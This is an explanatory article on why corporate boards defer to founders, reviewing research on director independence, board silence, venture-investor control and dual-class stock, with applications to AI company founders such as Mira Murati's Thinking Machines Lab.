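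A director in this position may have nothing to object to, as was allegedly true of Blue Bell's board before the listeria recall. Cases like this are the main evidence on the subject, since databases record who sat on a board and not what the directors saw. They come mostly from lawsuits and scandals, so they show that boards can miss vital information without showing how often they do. (OpenAI's directors gave a lack of candour as their reason for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023.)

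Technical AI risk is particularly hard for directors to judge. A listeria test follows a standard laboratory procedure, and any director can understand a positive result. A test of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon is much harder to interpret. If the model fails at the task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. The board could see a slide reporting "no dangerous capability found" in either case. To tell which explanation is right, a director would have to know how hard the testers tried, and the people who can explain that usually work for the founder.

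Directors also have a harder time getting outside help with AI than with finance. A listed company's accounts follow common rules, and an outside auditor checks them. Dangerous AI capabilities have no equally settled standard, and many of the people qualified to give a second opinion work for a competitor or own shares in one. Before a model's release, the company may be the only organisation with full access to it, so the regulators and journalists who sometimes alert a board to trouble can't easily do so. The company can also train and test a new version between quarterly board meetings.

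A director who can't assess a technical argument tends to assess the person making it. At a successful AI company, that person is often the founder, who has been right before when outsiders were sceptical, so the director comes to trust the founder's judgement.

### Shared schools, jobs and friends

Stock exchange rules don't automatically bar a CEO's friend from counting as an independent director. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) looked for social ties between directors and CEOs that the usual definition of independence leaves out, such as having attended the same university, served in the same branch of the military, come from the same region or worked in the same industry. By the conventional definition, 87 percent of boards were independent, but only 62 percent were when social ties also counted.

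Boards that were independent in both senses paid their CEOs less, linked pay more closely to results and were more likely to replace a CEO after poor performance. But the difference between 87 and 62 percent depends on what counts as a tie. Two people who studied at the same large university may never have met, and the measure also misses close friends whose CVs have nothing in common.

*Does the Rolodex Matter?*, a study in *Management Science*, similarly found that a CEO who belonged to the same social networks as several directors was less likely to lose the job over poor performance. This held after adjusting for the CEO's ability and for the possibility that connected directors simply knew more about the CEO. The second adjustment matters because a director who has known someone for twenty years may have good reason to think one bad year was bad luck. But no statistical adjustment can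 capture everything a friend knows, so some of the remaining effect could still come from directors who had good reason to be patient.

The results on pay are less consistent. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, distinguished between directors connected directly to the CEO and those who only had a friend in common. CEOs were paid more when they had a friend in common with directors, but not when they were directly connected. Their explanation is that outsiders can spot a direct friendship, so a director who has one is wary of looking too generous. Both kinds of connection were associated with fewer forced departures. If they are right, disclosure restrains favours that outsiders can easily see, such as a large pay package, but has less effect on a decision not to dismiss a CEO, which may never appear in the minutes.

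None of these studies assigned friends to boards at random. CEOs with wide networks may be better at the job, and boards that value harmony may recruit friends and avoid firing people. The network study also found that well-connected CEOs were more likely to get a better job after being forced out, which could reflect ability as easily as favouritism. The problem is probably worse at AI companies, where directors with deep technical knowledge will often have studied or worked with the people in charge. Excluding everyone with such a tie could rule out most of the people who understand the product.

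### Silence that looks like agreement

Directors who have doubts may underestimate how many colleagues share them. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group privately disagrees with something but assumes the others are content because nobody objects.

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, argue that pluralistic ignorance occurs on boards when a company is doing badly and helps explain why failing strategies survive. They surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Directors tended to underestimate how much their colleagues shared their concerns about strategy. They were likely to keep those concerns to themselves if nobody else was voicing any, and their silence then reassured the other directors.

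The size of the error can be surprising. Imagine a board of nine on which each director has an even chance of having doubts about the founder's plan. A director with doubts speaks up only one time in five, and a satisfied director has nothing to raise. If a colleague has said nothing, the chance that the colleague has doubts is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44 percent.

So a doubtful director who has heard nothing from eight colleagues should expect three or four of them to share her doubts. But she may read their silence as consent, even though her own isn't. If she wrongly thinks that people with doubts speak up four times in five, the same calculation gives a 17 percent chance that each silent colleague has doubts, and she expects only one of them to agree with her.

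Directors sometimes stay quiet because they fear looking foolish. Malenko, an economist who has modelled communication on boards, cites a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver in which 49 percent of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position. Many did not want to seem incompetent or badly informed in front of their peers. One director, explaining a vote for a controversial loan, said "it's hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect". A part-time director at an AI company has more reason than most to hold back a question about model testing if they aren't sure whether it is naive.

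These findings rest on what researchers heard from directors, who may remember having more doubts about a failing strategy than they had at the time. A survey also can't easily show that directors' silence caused the strategy to continue, because a company in trouble may have no better one.

Misreading colleagues does not explain every case in which directors give in. Blue Bell's directors had already voted to split Paul Kruse's two jobs before they gave in to him, so each of them knew that a majority favoured the split.

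### What dissent costs the dissenter

A director who opposes the founder bears most of the cost herself but shares the benefit with all the shareholders. Suppose Ruth Adler, the imaginary director with $300,000 a year in fees and $20 million of stock, could raise the company's value by 2 percent on average by challenging the founder over a bad acquisition. At a company worth $50 billion, shareholders would gain $1 billion, of which Adler's share would be $400,000. But if she has a one-in-three chance of losing a seat she would otherwise have kept for five more years, the challenge would cost her an average of $500,000 in fees. She would be better off financially saying nothing, even before considering the two other boards for which the founder recommended her.

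Adler owns far more stock than many directors do. A director with $1 million in stock would gain only $20,000 from the same challenge. Large shareholdings therefore make dissent more worthwhile when it would raise the share price, but they give directors another reason to keep quiet when they want to slow down a profitable product because it might harm outsiders.

Concern for reputation also discourages dissent. Malenko notes that directors who dissent are likely to face retaliation from management and pressure to resign. A study co-written by James Westphal, and summarised by the academic publisher Emerald, used survey responses from 760 outside directors at 300 companies to examine which directors are rewarded. Those most skilled at currying favour with fellow directors did best, ahead of those most involved in governance. Women and members of ethnic minorities were rewarded less than white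 men for the same amount of advice or flattery, and penalised more for the same amount of monitoring. Companies that recruit them in the hope of livelier debate may be asking for dissent from the directors who would be penalised most for it.

The survey can't prove that flattery brought the rewards, since directors who flatter may have other qualities that boards want. But its results fit the incentives, because sitting directors usually choose the candidates for the next vacancy, and few want a colleague known for causing trouble.

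Venture investors have slightly different incentives. Director's fees hardly matter to them and their stakes can be very large, so they have a strong financial reason to speak up when a founder is wasting money. But they also depend on getting to invest in the next promising company. Its founder can often choose between several offers, and may well call the last founder whose board the investor sat on.

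## Who controls the board of a young company, and when do founders lose control?

Venture investors need board votes to dismiss a founder, and most don't have enough after the first round of funding. They usually gain seats in later rounds. Graham and colleagues found that chief executives of listed companies tend to gain power over their boards the longer they stay, but startup founders usually lose it, and many are no longer chief executive after a few years.

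### How investors gain a majority

Startups don't have to publish their boards. For *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) identified directors from Form D filings, in which companies that sell shares privately name their directors to the US securities regulator. They filled gaps from a commercial database and looked up the remaining directors by hand. Their sample covers 7,780 American startups between 2002 and 2017, starting from each company's first venture funding.

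They sorted directors into executives, investors and independents, who neither worked for the startup nor had ties to its investors. By their definition, executives control the board if they have more than half the seats, or exactly half while investors have fewer, and the same rule applies to investors. Most other boards have shared control, in which independent directors have the deciding votes when executives and investors disagree.

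| Average seats after | Executives | Investors | Independents | Board size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Second round | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Third round | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Fourth round | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 5.8 |

After the first round, executives controlled 48 percent of boards and investors 20 percent. The median board had two executives and one investor. After the second round, the median board had two of each, plus an independent director with the tie-breaking vote, and 36 percent of boards had shared control. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62 percent. Control usually became shared before it passed from executives to investors. When executives lost control of a board, control became shared 71 percent of the time, and when shared control ended, investors took over 85 percent of the time.

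Investors gain board seats partly because founders sell them more of the company in every round. But Ewens and Malenko still found a shift in seats toward investors after adjusting for the founders' remaining stake.

Investors' preferred shares often let them veto a sale or a large investment even when they are a minority on the board. But to replace the CEO or start a sale, they need a majority of directors to act.

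The 62 percent figure covers only the 1,478 startups that had a fourth round in the data, which are a select group. The pattern was the same among companies that survived longer, so failures along the way don't seem to cause it. The "executives" also include hired managers, so a board can count as entrepreneur-controlled after the founder has left. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, is somewhat under-represented.

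Suppose Lena Ortiz and a co-founder start a software company with Ortiz as CEO. Each director has one vote, Ortiz can vote on her own dismissal, and dismissing her takes a majority of the whole board.

| After | Founders | Investors | Independents | Votes needed to dismiss Ortiz | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | The investor and the co-founder |
| Second round | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Both investors, plus the independent or the co-founder |
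| Third round | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | All three investors, plus the independent or the co-founder |

Ewens and Malenko would count the third board as investor-controlled, because investors hold half the seats and founders only a third. But a 3–3 tie leaves Ortiz in her job. If her co-founder then quits and gives up the seat, the investors have three of the five votes and can remove her on their own. Falling out with a co-founder could therefore weaken Ortiz's hold on her job more than another funding round would.

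The investors also have to agree with each other. Ewens and Malenko treat them as a single bloc, but an early investor who has known Ortiz for years might vote with her.

### Is the tie-breaking director neutral?

No law requires a private startup to have independent directors, and its large investors can watch the CEO themselves. Ewens and Malenko think independent directors are there mainly to mediate between founders and investors. An investor may want to sell early to return money to the fund, while the founder wants to wait. A tie-breaking director with no strong leaning can push both sides towards a compromise. Knowing this, investors are more willing to put in money and founders are more willing to put in years of work.

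The evidence fits this account fairly well. Independent directors were 19 percent more likely to be on the board after the first round if one of the investors had an unusual record of replacing CEOs. Independent directors were less likely to have the tie-breaking vote if the investors had backed the same founder or CEO before, in which case there was presumably more trust.

Malenko describes these directors as "mutually elected", so each side can block a candidate it distrusts, but the side that proposes the candidates still has an advantage. Suppose Ortiz and her investors rate every candidate from 0 (always sides with Ortiz) to 10 (always sides with the investors). The investors will accept anyone rated 4 or above, and Ortiz will accept anyone rated 6 or below. If Ortiz draws up the list, she will propose a 4, and if the investors do, they will propose a 6. Either person would pass as independent,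 but the two might vote differently on whether Ortiz should keep her job.

The independent director with the tie-breaking vote may also side with investors in the hope of getting another board seat. A venture investor who sits on ten boards can recommend a cooperative director for another one, which few founders can do. Ewens and Malenko found that 20 percent of independent directors had earlier professional connections to others on the board after the first financing round, and 30 percent did after the fourth. Nearly all of these connections were to investors, and only about 1 percent of independent directors had one to the entrepreneurs. If connected directors always voted with their contacts, investors would control 10 to 13 percent of the startups that seem to have shared control, and entrepreneurs would control 1 to 3 percent.

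The bias may be smaller than this. The average independent director in the sample held only 1.16 such seats over a career, so most never held a second. A quarter had been entrepreneurs and may have sympathised with the founder. Startups also usually pay independent directors in common stock, which is paid out after the investors' preferred shares when the company is sold, so these directors have little reason to support a low-priced sale that would only repay the investors. Still, any bias probably favours investors more often than founders, whereas the co-opted directors at listed companies seem to favour the CEO.

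### How often do boards replace founders?

The best-known figures on this come from Wasserman, and they suggest that boards do not always defer to founders. In *When Founders are Replaced* (2012), a talk at Stanford, Wasserman reported that half of founder-CEOs had lost the post within a little over four years of the company's founding, and that the board had initiated 73 percent of the replacements. Together these figures imply that boards pushed out more than a third of founder-CEOs in about four years. By the third round of funding, 52 percent of founders were no longer CEO.

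Many founders who lost the CEO job were doing well. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) examined the histories of 202 internet companies and found that a founder's risk of losing the job rose sharply after the company finished its product or raised a round of outside money, both of which founders usually celebrate.

This can be reconciled with Hermalin and Weisbach's theory, in which good results make a CEO safer, because the CEO's security in that theory depends on being better than the likely successor. A founder who is excellent at building a first product may be only average at running a sales force of 300, and a company with a finished product and money in the bank can attract much better candidates. The founder's advantage can therefore shrink even while the company is doing well. Each funding round may also add another investor to the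 board, making it more able to replace the founder at the same time as it gains a reason to.

Later research suggests that the change in who holds power matters more than success itself. *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering* (Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li, 2018) studied companies that went public between 1992 and 2002. Companies that had raised more funding rounds had fewer founders in executive posts, but faster sales growth had no such effect. Founders were also more likely to stay on as CEO when top managers had more specialised technical knowledge, which is relevant to AI developers.

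*New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) used data on 4,172 Danish startups to test the idea that boards replace founders whose ability doesn't match the quality of the business. If so, replacements should be most common at the worst and the best companies, and the results were consistent with this. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

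*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) found a much lower rate of replacement than Wasserman did. Of the 11,929 venture-backed companies it followed, all founded between 1995 and 2008, only about 15 percent had replaced even one founder. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wasserman counted founders who had been CEO, in a different set of companies, while Ewens and Marx counted founders replaced in any role across a broad sample, in which many companies may have failed before anyone thought of replacing a founder. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk that a founder at a well-funded company today will be replaced.

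Ewens and Marx also tested whether boards were right to replace founders. Boards tend to act when a company is already in trouble, so a simple comparison makes replacement look harmful. They therefore used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. When a state made these agreements easier to enforce, boards had more trouble hiring a replacement, for reasons unrelated to how the startup was doing. In this analysis, replacing a founder made a stock-market listing or an attractive sale more likely, especially when the founder had held a top post and then left the company altogether. Almost 40 percent of replaced founders appear to have stayed on. The method works only if the legal changes affected startups mainly through the supply of replacements. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the same laws also affect how easily a startup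 can hire engineers.

### Why have investors become less willing to act?

Most of the evidence that boards dismiss founders comes from companies founded before 2010, and founders have gained power since. Ewens and Malenko found that investors controlled 60 percent of boards after the second round among startups that first raised venture money in 2003, compared with about 25 percent for the 2013 group. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports on his blog that founders ran about 70 percent of Bay Area startups at their fourth major round, up from 53 percent in 2014.

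One reason founders keep control is that more investors, including mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds, now compete to fund startups. A founder with several offers can refuse the one that comes with a demand for control. Ewens and Malenko compared periods by investors' bargaining power, meaning how much of a company they got for their money. On average, executives controlled 46 percent of boards after the first round. Compared with periods when investors had middling bargaining power, that share was about 7 percentage points higher when their power was weakest and 13 points lower when it was strongest.

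Investors also care about their reputation among founders, because a fund's profits depend on very few companies. Ewens and Marx cite a sample of more than 22,000 venture-funded startups in which 75 percent ended up worth nothing and 0.39 percent reached a value of $500 million or more. Suppose replacing a weak founder would save a fund $10 million, and investing in one great company would earn it $500 million. Replacing the founder isn't worth it if word gets around and lowers the fund's chance of investing in such a company by more than 2 percentage points. Some venture firms advertise their restraint, such as Founders Fund, whose stated policy is never to replace a founder with a hired chief executive (Broughman and Wansley, *Risk-Seeking Governance*, 2023).

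Broughman and Wansley doubt that competition fully explains why investors defer to founders. If close monitoring makes a company more valuable, founders should accept it at the right price. They suggest instead that investors give founders job security in return for taking bigger risks. A fund can lose its money on most of its companies and still do well, but a founder has nearly everything in one company and might prefer to be careful. So investors let the founder take some cash out early, keep the job through a bad year and come out reasonably well if the company fails. Their argument rests mainly on a model and examples. If they are right, investors who let a founder stay on as CEO may also be pushing that founder to gamble, and the public bears some of the risk without being paid for it.

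The board terms a founder negotiates early can also stay in place after conditions change. According to research cited by Ewens and Malenko, only one of 213 venture contracts made board control depend on the company's financial performance. Investors who give up seats in a boom normally can't ask for them back until the company needs more money, even if results turn bad.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, raised billions of dollars with almost no board. Malenko describes its founder-CEO, Sam Bankman-Fried, as its only director. If so, no one else had the authority to question or dismiss him. The company collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Startups normally gain checks such as investors' board seats as they grow, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perils of Founder Worship* argues that investors can be so taken with a founder's mission and the promise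 of huge returns that they don't insist on these checks.

FTX is an extreme case, but a study of 614 startups involved in fraud cases also linked founder control to fraud. Startups with founder-controlled boards were 88 percent more likely to commit fraud than those with investor-controlled or shared boards, according to the study's findings as reported in *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein, 2026). This doesn't prove that founder control causes fraud, because founders who can talk investors out of board seats may also be better at misleading them about revenue.

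### Why are AI founders in such a strong position?

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, obtained unusually strong control terms at her startup, Thinking Machines Lab. In spring 2025 The Information reported, based on documents shown to potential investors, that her vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. With four other directors who have one vote each, Murati has five votes out of nine. If investors add four more directors, she has nine out of seventeen. Investors can therefore never reach a majority by adding seats, which is how they usually gain control. According to Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, Murati can block decisions such as accepting a takeover offer, firing executives and approving their pay.

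*The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the founding team's shares would also carry 100 times as many votes as standard shares. If nobody else holds such shares, the team needs to own only about 1 percent of the company to have a majority of shareholder votes. With that majority, the founders would decide any shareholder vote to change the board, as long as they vote together.

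Investors disagreed about whether these terms made sense. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that the terms defeat the main purpose of a board, because the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as when to sell. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures could see why someone might accept them. He reasoned that a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion dollars or two just to hire the team, and investors' preferred shares would entitle them to get their money back first, so they would risk little for a chance to own part of the next Google.

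Butler's argument depends on how scarce leading AI researchers are. That scarcity also makes a founder harder to dismiss, because researchers may follow the founder out, and other investors would readily fund their new company. But it can hurt founders too, since an extra vote like Mira Murati's at Thinking Machines doesn't stop employees from leaving. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that several important employees went back to OpenAI in January 2026. By November a third of the team had left, according to a Russian report on the company's $5 billion round (Statsenko, 2026).

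Very large early rounds help founders keep control in two ways. Investors who put $2 billion into a company worth $10 billion get only a fifth of it if the $10 billion includes their money, or a sixth if it doesn't. And a company with $2 billion in the bank doesn't have to raise more soon, so investors have fewer chances to renegotiate.

Current ownership figures show a smaller advantage for AI founders in general. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) covers rounds from 2021 to 2025 at companies that manage their shares through Carta's software. After a Series B, usually the second major round, the median AI founding team owned 27.3 percent of its company, compared with 21.8 percent for other founding teams. These figures don't directly measure board control, and with one vote per share neither group would have a majority. If founder shares carried ten votes each and all other shares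 carried one, a 27.3 percent stake would have about 79 percent of the votes.

A small group of founders has far more bargaining power than the median founder. In the second quarter of 2026, the top 5 percent of Series A companies raised money at valuations above $500 million, according to Walker (2026), who analyses Carta's data. He suspects that very large funds are competing for a few AI founders with impressive CVs.

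Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion within months. It announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. Finishing the product is one of Wasserman's triggers for replacing a founder, and at Safe Superintelligence that may not happen for years, if ever. We can't infer from this who controls the board, because investors could have bargained for seats when they funded the company.

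### Why might AI founders lose control later?

Founders who need a lot of money usually have to give up more control. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, internet startups no longer had to buy so much hardware. Ewens and Malenko found that, at the kinds of startup that benefited most, founders and other executives became about 19 percent more likely to control the board after the first funding round, and investors about 25 percent less likely, relative to other startups. AI developers are in the opposite position, because training large models is enormously expensive. So far, competition among investors seems to have mostly outweighed this pressure for the most sought-after founders, but it may not if money becomes scarcer.

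Founders who raise less money can keep more control but may end up with a smaller company, a trade-off Wasserman (2017) examined at 6,130 startups. A developer of large AI models can hardly choose to raise less, and investors who can't outvote a founder can still refuse to put in more money. Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, resigned as its CEO in March 2024 amid pressure from investors.

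In September 2026 Thinking Machines was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the valuation at $40 billion or more before the new money. Garfinkle notes that founders have to keep earning terms like Murati's, and that new investors will ask for ordinary terms after mediocre results. Nvidia could ask for a lot in return for funding half the round, but the company's value had more than tripled since January, so Murati may not have had to give up anything. In June she had argued publicly that AI has too few structural checks, according to Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*.

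## Is a deferential board bad for the company or for anyone else?

Researchers can't observe deference directly, so most study companies where the board is likely to defer, such as those with a founder as CEO, a founder who has a board majority, or multi-class stock. Their results conflict. Large companies run by their founders have tended to do well on the stock market, but startups whose founders keep control tend to sell their shares at lower prices. Nearly all of these studies measure only what shareholders gain or lose.

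### Why might a founder need protection from doubters?

Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that founders want control so they can carry out a plan they can't prove will work. The founder believes the plan will earn more than the market does, but part of it may be secret, and part may rest on experience or intuition that outsiders can't check.

Suppose the product is a year late. Investors can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, lazy or unlucky, so they want the power to replace the founder or close the company, while a founder who still believes in the plan wants the power to continue it. They can conflict without either side being selfish, since both want the highest return and disagree only about how to get it. Goshen and Hamdani think that more monitoring or disclosure can't settle this disagreement. In Hermalin's terms, an investigation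 would barely change the board's estimate of the founder.

Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first two car companies. They shut down the first after he kept perfecting the design instead of selling cars, and at the second they replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford insisted on controlling the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great business successes. But Leland renamed the second company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed, so the investors who pushed Ford out may not have regretted it. Goshen and Hamdani use the story to show why founders value control, but they accept that founders can be wrong.

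A board can think a founder is probably wrong and still be right to wait. Suppose investors have backed five companies that have each had a bad second year, and could recover $50 million from each by closing it. If they let all five continue, four will end up worth nothing and one will be worth $1 billion. Waiting brings in $1 billion, compared with $250 million from closing them all, even though four of the five founders were wrong. If the one success would be worth only $200 million, the investors should close all five. The argument for patience is therefore strongest where success is rare but enormous, and investors in AI developers hope for success on that scale.

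Overruling a founder can also do damage. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, describe a model by Jiang and Laux in which a board that serves shareholders often lets a CEO with a strong vision go ahead even when it thinks the CEO is wrong, because being overruled would weaken the CEO's motivation. In another model, by Chemmanur and Jiao, founders who could lose control after a disappointing year prefer projects that look good quickly to slower but more valuable ones. Multi-class stock removes that pressure but also lets an untalented founder shirk.

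### Do founder-led companies perform better?

*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) studied 2,327 large listed American companies between 1992 and 2002, of which 361 had a founder as CEO at some point. An equal investment in each founder-run company would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3 percent a year. After adjustments for industry, company age, the CEO's tenure and shareholding, and other characteristics, the gap was still 4.4 percent. Founder-run companies also spent up to 22 percent more on research and development and up to 38 percent more on capital investment. Fahlenbrach found no evidence that investors disliked these companies' mergers, though heavy spending can be a sign that nobody is restraining the founder.

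The high returns are puzzling because investors could easily find out which companies founders ran. If founders were reliably better, investors should already have bid up the shares, leaving only ordinary returns. Fahlenbrach considered several explanations, such as unexpectedly good profits, and found that none could explain a gap this large. The period also included the dot-com boom, so it may not be typical.

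Good performance might also be the reason a founder stays as CEO, rather than the result. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, tried to separate the two at 321 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500. They needed facts that affect whether a founder is CEO but don't otherwise affect current performance, so they chose the number of founders a company started with and the share of them who had died. A company with several founders is more likely to have one available to be CEO. After a hotel fire in 1980 killed two of the three founders of Arrow Electronics, including the CEO, the board put the third in charge.

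The measure of value was Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, which averaged 2.05. In a simple comparison, companies with a founder as CEO had a Q about 0.37 higher. One method based on founders' deaths and the number of founders gave an effect of 3, which is more than the average Q, and another gave 0.78. This is fairly good evidence that founders raised the value of these companies, but the size of the effect is unclear.

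Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, compares the returns of companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2024 with those of established listed companies of similar size and valuation. Over their first three years, the 309 technology companies with multi-class stock returned on average 18.6 percentage points more than these peers, while the 3,025 with a single class returned 2.4 points less. Outside technology, multi-class companies trailed their peers by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8. This small difference suggests that multi-class stock isn't good for companies in general.

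The two groups of technology companies also come from different periods. By Ritter's yearly counts, nearly half of the multi-class companies listed in 2015 or later, compared with 7 percent of the single-class companies. His method adjusts for general market swings, but technology companies that listed recently may have been stronger for reasons unrelated to their share structure. Many multi-class companies also have no founder in charge. Field and Lowry, whose study Adams and Ferreira review, found that a founder was CEO or chair at only about a third of the companies that listed with multi-class stock between 1988 and 2017.

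A few very successful companies can also raise an average a lot. If nine companies lose 10 percent and a tenth gains 300 percent, the average return is 21 percent. The index provider MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* uses medians, which a few big winners hardly affect, and finds the opposite. It compares 30 companies whose share classes separated votes from ownership with 30 single-class companies, and the median company in the first group trailed the market by more. These groups are small, and MSCI measured returns up to the end of 2025 instead of over three years.

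### What can founder control cost shareholders?

The evidence against founder control is strongest at private startups. In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) counted two levels of founder control, being CEO and controlling the board, at 6,130 American startups. Each level was associated with a pre-money valuation (the value of the existing shares at the price new investors pay) 17.1 to 22.0 percent lower. If the reductions compound, a startup worth $100 million with neither level of control would be worth $61 million to $69 million with both. The gap was especially large at startups at least three years old.

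Wasserman attributes the gap to the trade-off between keeping control and attracting money and skilled people. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, hired experienced executives, raised two large rounds of funding and gave investors three of the five board seats. The board then decided the company needed a CEO with stronger business skills and replaced him.

This doesn't prove that control itself lowers value. Investors who get control may pay more for their shares because of it. Wasserman compared some startups with themselves over time, which rules out lasting differences between companies as the explanation. But a startup whose prospects suddenly improve may attract both a higher price and new directors.

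Founders who keep control may also become overconfident. Ranft and O'Neill compared 91 founder-run companies with others of similar size in the same industries, according to a summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, *The Perils of Power*. The founders owned more stock, were more likely to chair the board and tended to have fewer independent outside directors. Ranft and O'Neill warn that early success can leave a company stuck in its old routines or make its founder feel invincible, and that poor governance makes the danger worse. This is a plausible account of how such companies fail, but the summary gives no failure rates to show whether they fail more often.

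Another study that Adams and Ferreira review, by Masulis, Wang and Xie, examined listed companies where insiders held a larger share of the votes than of the stock. The greater the gap, the more the CEO earned and the worse investors reacted to acquisitions. These correlations may reflect how little stock the insiders owned more than how many votes they had.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel object mainly to founder control that never expires. Even if a founder is the best leader when the company lists, age or a change in the industry can end that advantage. When Snap listed in 2017, its founders were 26 and 28 and had control for life, which could mean fifty years or more. Investors had good reason to want Sumner Redstone in charge of the media company Viacom in the 1990s. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak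 coherently. Public investors owned about 90 percent of the company but had no say in who controlled it.

Founders often have a reason to keep control after it has stopped being useful to the company. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company, and giving every share an equal vote would raise the company's value by $1 billion. The founder would gain $100 million. If control is worth $150 million to the founder in pay, prestige and other benefits, the founder will refuse the change, and the other shareholders will miss out on $900 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel would therefore let multi-class stock expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend it.

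### Can both sets of results be right?

The studies look at companies of different ages, define founder control differently and measure different outcomes.

| Study | Companies | Sign of founder control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserman | Private startups | Founder is CEO or controls the board | Lower share price in funding rounds |
| Ritter | Newly listed companies | Multi-class stock | Higher average returns in technology, little difference elsewhere |
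| Fahlenbrach | Large listed companies | Founder is CEO | Higher returns |
| Adams, Almeida and Ferreira | Fortune 500 companies | Founder is CEO | Higher valuation |

The effect of multi-class stock on a company's value seems to depend on how long the company has been listed. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, whose results Adams and Ferreira report, matched 563 multi-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the year they listed, the multi-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the others. They kept some advantage for six years, but from the seventh year their Q was about 0.2 lower than that of the single-class companies. Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early advantage. Kim and Michaely found that share prices rose 4.4 percent when mature companies announced that they were giving up multi-class stock, but didn't rise when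 young companies announced the same. These results are what Bebchuk and Kastiel would expect, though Adams and Ferreira still consider the evidence on value inconclusive.

Time since listing can't explain why founder control goes with lower prices at startups, which haven't listed. Selection may explain some of the findings on founder control. In *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?*, Broughman and Fried (2020) estimate that a founder who has just raised venture money has a 0.4 percent chance of having real control of a listed company for three years. Studies of founders at listed companies therefore leave out nearly all founders, including those whose companies failed. Investors also probably leave control with the founders they rate most highly. Those founders may do well, but that wouldn't show that other boards should defer to their founders.

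Survivorship bias among companies that are already large seems to be a smaller problem. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira traced companies that were large in 1998 back in time, while Anderson and Reeb followed companies that were large in 1992 forward, and their estimates were similar. But both studies began with companies that had already succeeded.

Returns and valuations also measure different things. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million under ordinary governance, but investors fear the founder and pay only $80 million. If the founder turns out as bad as feared, the investors can still earn a normal return because they paid less. If the founder turns out to be harmless, the value rises to $100 million and they earn an extra 25 percent. Ritter's figure therefore shows that multi-class technology companies did better on average than their first-day prices implied, but not that they did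 better than they would have with stronger boards.

### What difference does the board make?

Hermalin and Weisbach's survey linked a board's composition to its decisions on acquisitions, takeover defences, executive pay and CEO replacement, but not to the company's performance. These decisions may not show up in performance partly because the biggest ones are rare. Suppose greater board independence led to one extra good CEO dismissal a year for every 50 companies, and each dismissal raised the company's value by 10 percent. The average gain across the 50 companies would be 0.2 percent a year, which would be very hard to detect among ordinary share price movements.

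Founders' extra votes don't always prevent a dismissal. Aran, Broughman and Pollman, whose study Adams and Ferreira describe, followed 79 venture-backed companies with multi-class stock. In an average year, 7.0 percent of these companies' CEOs resigned or were replaced, compared with 7.6 percent at similar single-class companies. Poor performance affected CEO turnover about as much in both groups. With only 79 multi-class companies, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

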